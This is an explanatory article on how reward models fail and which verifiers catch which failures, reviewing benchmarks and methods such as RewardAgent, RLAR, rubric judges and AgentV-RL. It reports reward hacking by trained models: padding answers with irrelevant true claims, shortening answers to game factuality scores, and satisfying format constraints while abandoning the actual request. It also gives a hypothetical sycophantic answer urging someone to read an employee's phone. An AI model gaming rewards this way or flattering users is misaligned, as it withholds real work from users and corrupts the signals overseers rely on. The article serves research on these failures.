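# Which Failures of Reward Models Different Types of Verifier Cover

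## What reward models score and what verifiers check

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Companies that train language models use it in place of human raters, who are too slow and costly to grade every response. The score only approximates human judgment, and some of its errors are systematic. For example, an answer can score highly because it is long, flattering or confident. Developers therefore often add verifiers, which are separate checks, by a program or another model, of whether a response meets a stated criterion, such as having the right final number or passing a set of code tests. Because each verifier checks only one criterion, the choice of verifiers determines which of the reward model's errors go uncorrected.

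### From pairs of responses to a score

Training data for a reward model consists of comparisons. A person, or increasingly another language model, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The pick becomes the "chosen" response and the other the "rejected" one. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the procedure, developers then copy an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on these comparisons. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

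P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

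The formula has no term for truth, safety or valid reasoning, so these affect the score only to the extent that raters noticed them and based their choices on them. Raters also often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% on a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic.

There are two main uses for the score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. In reinforcement learning it does: training adjusts the policy, as the model under training is known, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximize

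E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, and the KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model the policy started as. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. A popular variant, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

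Errors in the score matter so much because both uses search for its maximum. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) points out that a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain one that exploits the reward model.

### A worse answer with a higher score

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using scores from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. A correct answer, which named quantum superposition as the underlying idea, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A third answer kept the error, added a closing clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is, and scored 4.66. Best-of-n would return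 this third answer because it picks the one with the highest score.

Two failures combine here. The reward model barely registers a factual error, and it gives extra credit for length. The full list of failures that matter for the choice of verifiers is somewhat longer:

- factual errors, such as the wrong concept in the example;
- broken instructions, as when the user asks for an emoji after every sentence and the response has only one;
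- reasoning errors, where a step does not follow, whether or not the final answer is right;
- code bugs;
- unsafe outputs, meaning help with something harmful, along with the opposite mistake of refusing a harmless request;
- sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment;
- biases of style, of which length is the best known and formatting and a confident tone are others.

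Developers tend to first add verifiers that check for factual errors and violated instructions, as in the RewardAgent system. Other reward model failures need different checks.

### Types of verifier

Nine types of check come up repeatedly in the literature.

- An answer checker is a program that compares a final answer with a reference answer. It ignores how the response got there.
- Code execution runs a program, usually against a set of tests, and reports whether the results are as expected.
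- A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by the rules of logic.
- A fact checker with retrieval splits a response into claims, searches for documents that bear on each one, and assesses whether they support it.
- A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless, often by category of harm.
- A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning and not only its result.
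- An LLM judge with a rubric is a language model that marks a response against a written list of criteria, one by one.
- An agentic verifier is a judge that works in several steps and uses tools, such as search or running code, before it returns a verdict.
- Paired prompts ask the policy the same question twice and change only the opinion that the user states. If the answer shifts toward the stated opinion, that is evidence of sycophancy.

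Answer checkers, code execution and proof checkers reach their verdicts by computation. Most other verifiers depend on a model's judgment, and *Veritas* (2026) notes that their verdicts inherit that model's biases. A rubric makes the criteria explicit, but a model still judges whether the response meets each one. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers yes, partly or no for each criterion. These answers count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the rubric score is their weighted average. A response that fully meets a criterion of weight 3 and fails one of weight 1 gets 0.75.

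An ordinary LLM judge and an agentic verifier differ in the evidence available to them. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) defines the ordinary judge as a function from a response and some supplied context to a verdict. Such a judge cannot find out what a piece of code does when it runs, or whether a drug dosage matches current prescribing information, unless the answer is in the context or in what the model learned in training. An agentic verifier can gather that evidence itself. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, extracts the claims made in a completed task, runs checks on them, and keeps the results so that a person can replay the decision.

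### Two kinds of error, and a gap that is neither

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a response that fails the criterion, and a false negative when it rejects one that meets it. Avoiding both can be hard because, as *VerifierBench* (2026) points out, a verifier has to accept all the valid solutions and reject all the invalid ones, whereas someone solving the task needs only one valid solution. One of the paper's examples is a false negative, in which a verifier rejected a harmless read-only database query because the list of permitted tools left out the one the query used.

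How much a verifier's error rate matters depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a policy gives 100 responses to a hard problem and 10 are correct. A verifier that misjudges 10% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones would accept 9 of the 10 correct responses and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the responses it accepts would be wrong.

A bad response can also get through without any error by the verifier. An answer checker that accepts a correct number at the end of invented reasoning has applied its criterion properly, because the criterion does not include the reasoning. Catching this failure requires a different type of verifier, not a more accurate answer checker. Coverage therefore depends on which types of verifier are present, while false positives and false negatives reflect how accurately each one applies its criterion.

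### How benchmarks measure the failures

To test a reward model, researchers collect prompts with responses whose quality they already know and count how often the better response gets the higher score. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, the first widely used test of this kind, from pairs of responses in chat, safety and reasoning. Its code section pairs correct programs with buggy ones in six programming languages. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that scores on RewardBench were close to saturation by March 2026, leaving it little to measure.

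*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model has to score the one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. The sixth, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers to others. The table gives the highest score for each domain in the results of Malik and colleagues and of Weng and colleagues.

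| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them planted | 87.2% (LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u" | 71.0% (hybrid reward of Weng and colleagues) |
| Math | 183 | Wrong final answer | 89.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge) |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where a refusal was right | 96.9% (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2) |
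| Focus | 495 | They miss the question, for instance by answering a similar one | 98.4% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Ties | 102 | They are not among the several right answers | 97.3% (hybrid reward of Weng and colleagues) |

No single model leads in every domain. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a plain Bradley-Terry model trained, according to *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, on 26 million comparisons. It is nearly perfect on focus but scores only 77.6% on math. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, scores 12 points higher on math and 18 points lower on focus. It dates from 2025, so its math score is probably lower than what the best current models would get. The hybrid reward of Weng and colleagues has the highest overall average in these results, 85.1%. It averages a rubric score, a general impression and, where a prompt has constraints that a program can test, the pass rate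 of those tests. It raised the underlying model's score on precise instructions from 61.8% to 71.0%. Precise instructions are still the weakest domain for reward models on this benchmark, even though a simple program can often check them exactly and Malik and colleagues used programs to label that domain.

An average can also hide a large drop in one domain. When *VERA* (2026) adapted an 8-billion-parameter judge on general preference data, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 81.4% to 50.4% on safety but rose in the other five domains. Even a high safety score can mislead, because a reward model could do very well by always favoring refusals. Each safety item, as Malik and colleagues describe it, compares one refusal with three responses that comply.

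RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger example, tests for that mistake. Its four domains are chat (129 prompts, all about factual errors), code (228), math (529) and safety (441). Of the safety prompts, 157 sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the right response is to help. To measure style bias, Liu and colleagues also wrote each right and each wrong response in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. "Hard" accuracy counts only the comparisons in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024 the best model overall averaged 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code. Its hard accuracy across all domains was 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Weng and colleagues list the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 at 92.8% overall and 86.5% on hard comparisons.

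A reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling much better than in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between the score and the quality of the selected answers. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, those scoring from about 50% to 68% produced similarly good policies, and some high scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy.

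The domains also only partly match the list of failures. Both benchmarks grade math responses by the final answer, so a response with a faulty step and a correct result counts as right. RewardBench 2 has no code domain, so *RM-OPD* (2026), which tests math, code and safety together, took its code samples from other benchmarks. The omission matters because reward models can judge code poorly. Frick and colleagues used unit tests to label responses to programming problems and found that 2024 reward models picked the correct program over an incorrect one between 44% and 74% of the time. Many of the models selected worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

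Neither RewardBench 2 nor RM-Bench has a domain for sycophancy. Their prompts do not systematically vary what the user believes or hopes to hear, so a reward model could rank first on both and still score responses higher for agreeing with the user.

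## The case for a separate verifier for each failure

One way to cover more failures is to keep the reward model and add a verifier for each thing it misses. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, argued for this design and built RewardAgent to test it. A preference score carries information about style and helpfulness that a simple check cannot replace, but it neglects some kinds of correctness that a check can establish. Different prompts also call for different checks. The total reward is therefore

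r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y), summed over the checks i selected for x

Here r_RM is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and aᵢ is the result of check i. The constants λ and wᵢ set how much each part counts. A developer can cover another failure by adding a term, without retraining the reward model, and can see which term lowered a response's reward.

### How RewardAgent scores a response

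A language model called a router selects the checks. It reads the prompt and a short description of each available check, but not the response. It should select the factuality check if a response might make claims about the world, and the constraint check if the prompt sets requirements such as length, keywords or format. Leaving out an irrelevant check saves money and avoids any errors it would have made.

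The factuality agent uses a language model to identify the main points on which two responses disagree. The model writes a search query for each point, gathers evidence from a search engine or its own knowledge, and scores both responses against that evidence. If the responses disagree only on whether the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 or 1899, the agent checks only that date, however many other facts they contain. Earlier tools looked up every claim, which Peng and colleagues considered too inefficient for computing rewards. However, the agent misses any error that both responses share, because it checks only the points on which they differ.

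The instruction agent checks hard constraints, meaning those a program can test, such as a word limit. A language model extracts these constraints from the prompt, writes a Python function for each one and runs the functions on the response. If a function crashes, the model receives the error message and repairs the code. Each function returns 1 or 0, and the agent's score is their average. If a prompt sets a 100-word limit and forbids commas, a response that meets the limit but contains a comma scores 0.5. The agent ignores soft constraints, such as a friendly tone.

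RewardAgent then adds up the scores, with λ and every weight set to 1. A high preference score can therefore outweigh a failed check, whereas a gate would reject any response that failed the check.

### What the two checks added

The base reward model was ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, ran the router and both agents. Peng and colleagues tested the system on the chat domain of RM-Bench, the knowledge questions of JudgeBench (a set of difficult response pairs for testing judges) and their own benchmark, IFBench. IFBench has 444 pairs of responses to instructions with three to five constraints. In each pair, one response meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one (exactly one in 264 of the pairs).

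ArmoRM alone averaged 56.5% accuracy across the three benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%, while RewardAgent averaged 72.5%. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2% on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, and from 59.5% to 78.0% on the IFBench pairs with a single broken constraint.

To find out what each agent contributed, the researchers replaced it with a single step in which GPT-4o mini scored the response directly.

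| Version of RewardAgent | RM-Bench chat | JudgeBench knowledge | IFBench (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, chosen by the router | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| Factuality agent replaced | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Instruction agent replaced | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Both replaced | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Right agent chosen by hand | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |

Replacing the factuality agent lowered the score on RM-Bench by 19 points and on IFBench by only 2. Replacing the instruction agent lowered the IFBench score by 15 points and changed the other two benchmarks by no more than about 2 points. With both replaced, the average was 57.7%, hardly better than ArmoRM alone. So the gain came from comparing claims with evidence and running code rather than from a second model's opinion.

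The separation was less clean in a version built on Llama3-8B Instruct and a small coding model. Replacing its instruction agent lowered the RM-Bench score from 66.4% to 58.0% but raised the JudgeBench score from 52.9% to 57.5%. The router was probably part of the problem. When the researchers chose the agent by hand, the Llama version reached 73.1% on JudgeBench, a gain of 20 points. Choosing by hand was easy here because each benchmark targets one known failure, but an ordinary prompt doesn't come with that information.

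The factuality agent relied on the model's memory by default, and giving it Google search results lowered the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%. Most of the loss was on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results may have misled the model. The lower score is a weak reason to give up on search, since a model's memory cannot supply facts newer than its training data.

The checks also improved training. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and paired the best-scoring response with the worst. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Before this training, the model answered 54.8% of TriviaQA's general knowledge questions correctly. Training on pairs chosen by ArmoRM's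 preference score alone lowered this to 51.6%, while training on RewardAgent's pairs raised it to 55.3%. On IFEval, a test of hard constraints, the score rose from 43.3% to 52.7% with ArmoRM's pairs and to 58.2% with RewardAgent's.

These results are good evidence that two targeted checks fix the two failures they target, but weaker evidence that the same approach will work for other failures. Peng and colleagues did not use the code, math or safety domains of RM-Bench. They built only the two checks, which they saw as addressing current weaknesses of reward models, and asked other researchers to develop more. Reasoning is another way to do well on these benchmarks, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model prompted as a judge with no agents, averaged 69.1%.

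### A response that passes both checks

Suppose a shop owner reports that the till was short on ten days last month, that an employee named Dana worked on eight of those days, and that Dana must therefore be stealing. The owner asks for a Python function that returns the share of short days on which Dana worked, with a comment of under 50 words that includes the word "evidence". The response contains this function:

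```python
def share(short_days, dana_days):
    both = [d for d in short_days if d in dana_days]
    return len(both) / len(dana_days)
```

The comment congratulates the owner on their detective's instincts. It says that eight out of ten is 80%, calls this strong evidence, and advises the owner to get proof by reading the messages on Dana's phone during a break.

The comment is short enough and contains the required word, so the instruction check gives full marks. A factuality check finds no error either, because eight out of ten is 80% and a web search can't establish what Dana did. But the response fails in four other ways. It flatters the owner and endorses an accusation. Its reasoning is poor, because if Dana worked on 20 of the month's 25 trading days, or 80%, we would expect an innocent Dana to have worked on about eight of the ten short days. The function wrongly divides by the number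 of days Dana worked, so it returns 8/20, or 0.4, instead of 0.8. And the advice about the phone encourages the owner to invade someone's privacy.

A careful response with a correct function could also get full marks from both checks. The two verifier terms would then cancel out, and the ranking would depend only on the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to flattery, the worse response would rank higher.

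Peng and colleagues would address these failures by adding more terms to the reward. Running the function on a few test cases would expose the bug, and a safety classifier might catch the advice. But the router would first have to call these checks, and it sees only the prompt, so it probably wouldn't call a safety check for a request to calculate a percentage. It is also less clear what program or search would detect the flattery.

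### Later factuality checks and how models get around them

A factuality check that works well for choosing between two responses can have side effects in training, because a model can make fewer errors by making fewer claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) scored long answers with VeriScore, a fact checker that searches the web for evidence on each claim. They cut its time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, which made it practical for reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only the share of claims with support, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers.

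Rewarding detail as well led to a different problem. In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and nearly all its claims were true, but it hardly addressed the question.

Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance together:

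F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number with support. J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. For example, one answer might have 9 claims, all supported, and another 50 claims, of which 40 are supported. The accuracy term is 0.90 for the short answer and 0.78 for the long one, so accuracy alone favors the short answer even though it has 31 fewer supported claims. With natural logarithms, the detail term is 2.30 for the short answer and 3.71 for the long one. If J is the same for both, the long answer wins whenever λ, the weight on the detail term, is above about 0.08, despite its ten unsupported claims. Choosing λ therefore also means choosing how many errors to tolerate.

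Across six benchmarks, this reward lowered the rate of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points on average and increased the number of supported claims by 23%. A language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time, so the training did not lower overall quality.

Later work suggests that a relevance term does not always stop padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, a reward that also combines claim counts with a relevance term. The relevance term contributed so little that a true claim earned the same reward whether or not it addressed the prompt. Every method that gave long answers included such filler claims in about two fifths of them, and the FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims. Two other rewards in the comparison had different defects. FAITH gave credit for brevity, and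 KnowRL looked up Wikipedia pages by title, so its factuality term did nothing for free-form questions, which have no such title.

Efforts to prevent overly brief answers have had mixed success too. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried two remedies. In one, a language model compared each new answer with one the model gave before training, and the new answer earned a point if it was more informative, regardless of accuracy. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims, probably because the old answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate new ones despite its instructions. The other remedy divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the old one. According to the paper, the choice depends on the application, since more detailed answers are more likely to contain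 errors.

A more direct remedy is to measure what an answer leaves out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, and the share of the answer's claims that are true. It prepares a checklist of facts in advance and uses a trained model to judge truthfulness, which avoids web searches during training. The checklist contains only verified facts that the base model could already state, so the recall reward can stop the model from leaving those facts out but does not reward it for adding new ones.

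Another option is a yes-or-no reward for the whole answer, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses as a baseline alongside a claim-by-claim reward. Adding true claims doesn't increase this reward, so it doesn't encourage padding. However, each extra claim could be false and forfeit the whole reward, which again favors saying little.

Declining to answer is the extreme case of saying little. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer whenever p is above (1 + r)/2. With r at −0.9, it should abstain only when p is below 5%, and with r at 0, when p is below 50%. In principle, a developer could set the level of caution by adjusting r. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tested five values from −1 to 0, with a separate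 training run for each. At −1, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, by much more than the arithmetic predicts, and raising r further produced no clear gradation.

Besides these problems with what the reward counts, a fact checker can be wrong because it searched badly. *OpenFC* (2026) trains the checker to search better. If training rewards only the verdict, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful investigation. OpenFC adds a bonus of up to 0.15 for using tools efficiently, but gives it only after a minimum number of calls, so the checker can't get it by stopping early. The bonus then shrinks as redundant searches accumulate.

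### Constraints met at the cost of content

RewardAgent's instruction agent did not check soft constraints such as style. *VerIF* (2025) checks these with a large reasoning model and checks hard constraints by running code. *STAIF* (2026) trains on the two kinds in separate stages, using preference data for soft constraints and program checks for hard ones.

A verifier that checked every constraint perfectly would still not check whether a response fulfils the request itself, and this matters a great deal in training. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward for each constraint that a Python function could confirm. They also built a benchmark called IFBench (unrelated to the one by Peng and colleagues) because models had overfitted to the 25 constraint types in IFEval. Its 300 prompts cover 58 types of constraint,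 such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. It tests how well a language model obeys constraints, not how well a reward model chooses between responses.

One of their models, Tülu 3 8B, improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on this IFBench and from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval. But its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of responses. One prompt in the study contained a math problem about the price of flowers and instructions to write at least 972 words, include several particular words and highlight some text. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never solved the problem.

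Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model back. If a response met the constraints, they added 1 to its reward when its preference score was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%, losing most of the gain. They used the preference score to correct the verifier, whereas RewardAgent uses verifiers to correct the preference score.

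More recent models have the same problem. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested frontier models on Pyatkin's IFBench and had three strong language models rate how well each response answered the underlying request. Models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the constraint check but was rated 2.00 out of 10. Without the constraint, it had answered the same request with a substantive explanation rated 9.33.

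The same researchers trained five model configurations with a constraint reward. On average, the share of prompts on which the models met every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which had been hardest for the models, and responses to those prompts became much shorter. Quality dropped by 1.26 points even where a model had already met the constraint before training.

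Bayes' rule shows what the reward leaves out. For a request x with constraints c, the probability of a response y satisfies

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is whether the response meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second is how plausible the response would be as an answer to the request alone, which the constraint reward doesn't measure. Simply rewarding that plausibility, as estimated by the original model, backfired. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so one small model's responses grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, while their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

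Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, therefore rewards plausibility only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without, and the plausibility of these two answers sets the lower and upper limits. A response within the range gets a small bonus if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range keeps its ordinary reward, and one above it gets no reward. CALIF raised the share of prompts with all constraints met to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59. It preserved the content of the answers, but improved constraint-following less than half as much as the unprotected reward did. It needs no extra judge, whereas Pyatkin's remedy needs a reward model.

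### Votes from many narrow judges

Building and maintaining a verifier for every failure takes a lot of work. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) proposes an easier way to add checks by prompting existing language models to judge one aspect of a response each. These aspect verifiers return only yes or no, and their votes are easier to combine than scores from different reward models, which are on different scales. A response's score is the share of aspect verifiers that approve it, and best-of-n returns the response with the highest score.

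The researchers made 20 aspect verifiers by giving ten prompts to each of two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Four of the prompts were for step-by-step checks of a solution's mathematics, logic, facts or unit conversions. The other six were for checking general correctness by different methods, such as testing edge cases or explaining the solution in another way. For each subject, the researchers kept the subset of verifiers that worked best on a validation set.

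One problem was to count the whole numbers from 100 to 200 that are 3 more than a multiple of 4 and cannot be turned into a clock time by inserting a colon. The proposed solution considered only numbers ending in zero, such as 130 and 140, and concluded that there were none. Four of five judges rejected it, but the fifth, which summarized the solution, approved it. In another example, the judge that checked unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem had no units. If such a judge approves every response, it doesn't harm the ranking, but it uses compute without adding information.

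With 16 responses per question, voting generally did better than a reward model on competition mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, voting reached 66.0% on mathematics, against 61.7% for the reward model and 59.0% for picking the most common answer. With 256 responses, voting reached 69%, while the other two methods leveled off at around 61%. But for GPT-4o, the reward model did better on mathematics, at 80.7% against 76.3%. It also did better on programs written by Gemma-2-9B, picking a correct one 51% of the time, against 32% for voting.

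Using several different judges usually worked better than calling the single best judge the same number of times, which supports the idea that different judges catch different errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception on graduate-level science questions, scoring 49% with different judges and 55% with the best judge repeated. Every judge's vote also counts equally, even when the judge is unsure or irrelevant.

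These judges are easy to create but take many calls to run. The selected set for programming had 14 members, so choosing among 16 programs took 224 calls per problem. The judges read the code without running it, so they lack the advantage that RewardAgent's instruction agent gets from executing its checks. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest adding judges for harmful content and other safety properties, but their experiments covered only correctness in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

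### Finding or writing a check for each task

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates building the checks. It starts with a library containing one general reward model. For each training example, a language model, GPT-5 by default, uses the prompt, the response and a reference answer to decide whether the library has a suitable tool. If not, it adds one. For a subjective task, it searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models, for a specialized reward model of up to 10 billion parameters, then downloads it and writes the code to run it. For an objective task, it plans several possible checks and writes a Python script for the best one. Unlike RewardAgent's router, it receives the response, and it is not limited to checks prepared in advance.

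The researchers trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. RLAR raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 37.8 to 41.7 and that of Qwen3-8B from 29.1 to 47.2. Using GPT-5 to judge every response gave averages of 39.9 and 45.9, and took about five times as many tokens from the paid model and four times as many GPU hours as RLAR. Rewards hand-designed for each task did worse than RLAR on average, at 33.6 for the Llama model and 44.4 for the Qwen model. RLAR's scripts checked more than the hand-designed rewards did, adding test cases and formatting checks.

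In the same experiment, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 32.0% to zero with any of three fixed reward models. Qwen3-8B had learned to put its answers in the format another dataset required, and the reward models did not penalize this. With RLAR, the score rose to 93.7%.

Choosing better among reward models can only help so much. On 400 items from RewardBench 2, the best single reward model was right 87.2% of the time, and GPT-5.1 choosing among 50 models for each item reached 90.4%. Averaging the scores of all 50 gave only 51.5%. A perfect chooser would have reached 93.5% overall but only 76.2% on precise instructions. None of the 50 models was right on the remaining precise-instruction items, nearly a quarter of them, so a program that tests whether a response meets the constraint would help more there than a better choice of model.

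RLAR rarely used such programs. It wrote 118 scripts, of which 112 ran, but 96.4% of its calls during training went to reward models, and more than half of all calls went to a single one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the scripts still significantly reduced performance on mathematics and programming. When its search found no specialized model, RLAR used a general reward model, and 91% of those cases were essay writing or filling in missing passages. Style matters a lot in these tasks, so a reward model's biases are most likely to go uncorrected there.

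RLAR's quality control is also modest. Before adding a script to its library, RLAR reviews the code and confirms that it runs and returns a number, but this doesn't show that the script's verdicts are right. For downloaded models, it relies on their published descriptions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading description could lead RLAR to select a poor model. The scripts that RLAR wrote include checks for unit tests, contradictions, consistency between steps and forbidden content, but none of them checks for sycophancy.

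## The case for one general judge

RewardAgent and RLAR both depend on a person or model thinking of a failure and building a check for it. A developer can instead give one capable language model written criteria and tools, and have it judge everything. The developer then covers a new failure by adding a sentence to the criteria. "Does not treat a coincidence as proof of guilt" is a clear criterion for the shop owner's question about Dana, although no short program could test it. Unlike RewardAgent's router, the judge also reads the response, so it can react to bad advice that the prompt gave no reason to expect.

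Using one general judge works only if the judge applies the criteria correctly and the criteria include what matters. Most of the evidence for and against the approach concerns one of these two conditions.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted average of a judge's marks, as Weng and colleagues did, but also allow negative weights for things a response should avoid. The judge marks each criterion 1 if it holds for the response and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

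R = [Σ w · g (positive weights) + Σ |w| · (1 − g) (negative weights)] / Σ |w| (all weights)

where w is a criterion's weight and g its mark. The result is always between 0 and 1.

A rubric for the shop owner's request might have four criteria:

- the function returns 0.8 on the owner's figures (weight 5);
- the comment points out that Dana works most days anyway (weight 3);
- the response suggests reading Dana's messages (weight −4);
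- the response calls the figure strong evidence (weight −2).

The bad response that passed both of RewardAgent's checks would earn 0 out of 14. Another response might have a correct function and make no claim about strong evidence, but leave out Dana's usual schedule and still suggest reading the messages. It would earn 5 + 2 = 7 points, for a reward of 0.5. As in RewardAgent's sum, good marks on one criterion can make up for a serious failure on another.

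Someone also has to write the criteria. Physicians wrote them for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, but training sets are usually too large for that, so a language model writes them instead, and it can write them badly. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B by having it write a rubric from each prompt and then judge the responses with it. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% without a rubric to 50.6% with one. In a sample of the failures, the most common causes were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were irrelevant or too rigid (24.1%). The model wrote each rubric before seeing the responses, so it could not base the criteria on how they differed.

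### Verifiers that gather their own evidence

An ordinary judge reads a response once and can miss a plausible mistake. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by checking each mathematical solution in both directions. A forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. A backward agent starts from the final answer and checks whether it meets every condition in the problem. Suppose a problem asks for a positive number, and the solution solves the equation correctly but reports the negative root. The forward agent might approve the solution because every step is valid, but the backward agent should notice that the answer isn't positive.

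Each agent first plans by splitting the solution into small checks. It then carries out the checks one by one, writing and running Python code where a calculation would help, and finally answers "True" or "False". The probability the model gives to "True" is the score that best-of-n uses to rank the solutions.

The researchers trained a single model with 4 billion parameters to play both roles. They first trained it to imitate 15,000 verifications written by a language model, all with the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows how often the selected answer was right when each verifier chose among 128 solutions.

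| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL's verifier (4B) | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, the same base model judging in one pass | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), a preference reward model | 53.8% | 87.6% | 39.7% | 36.7% |

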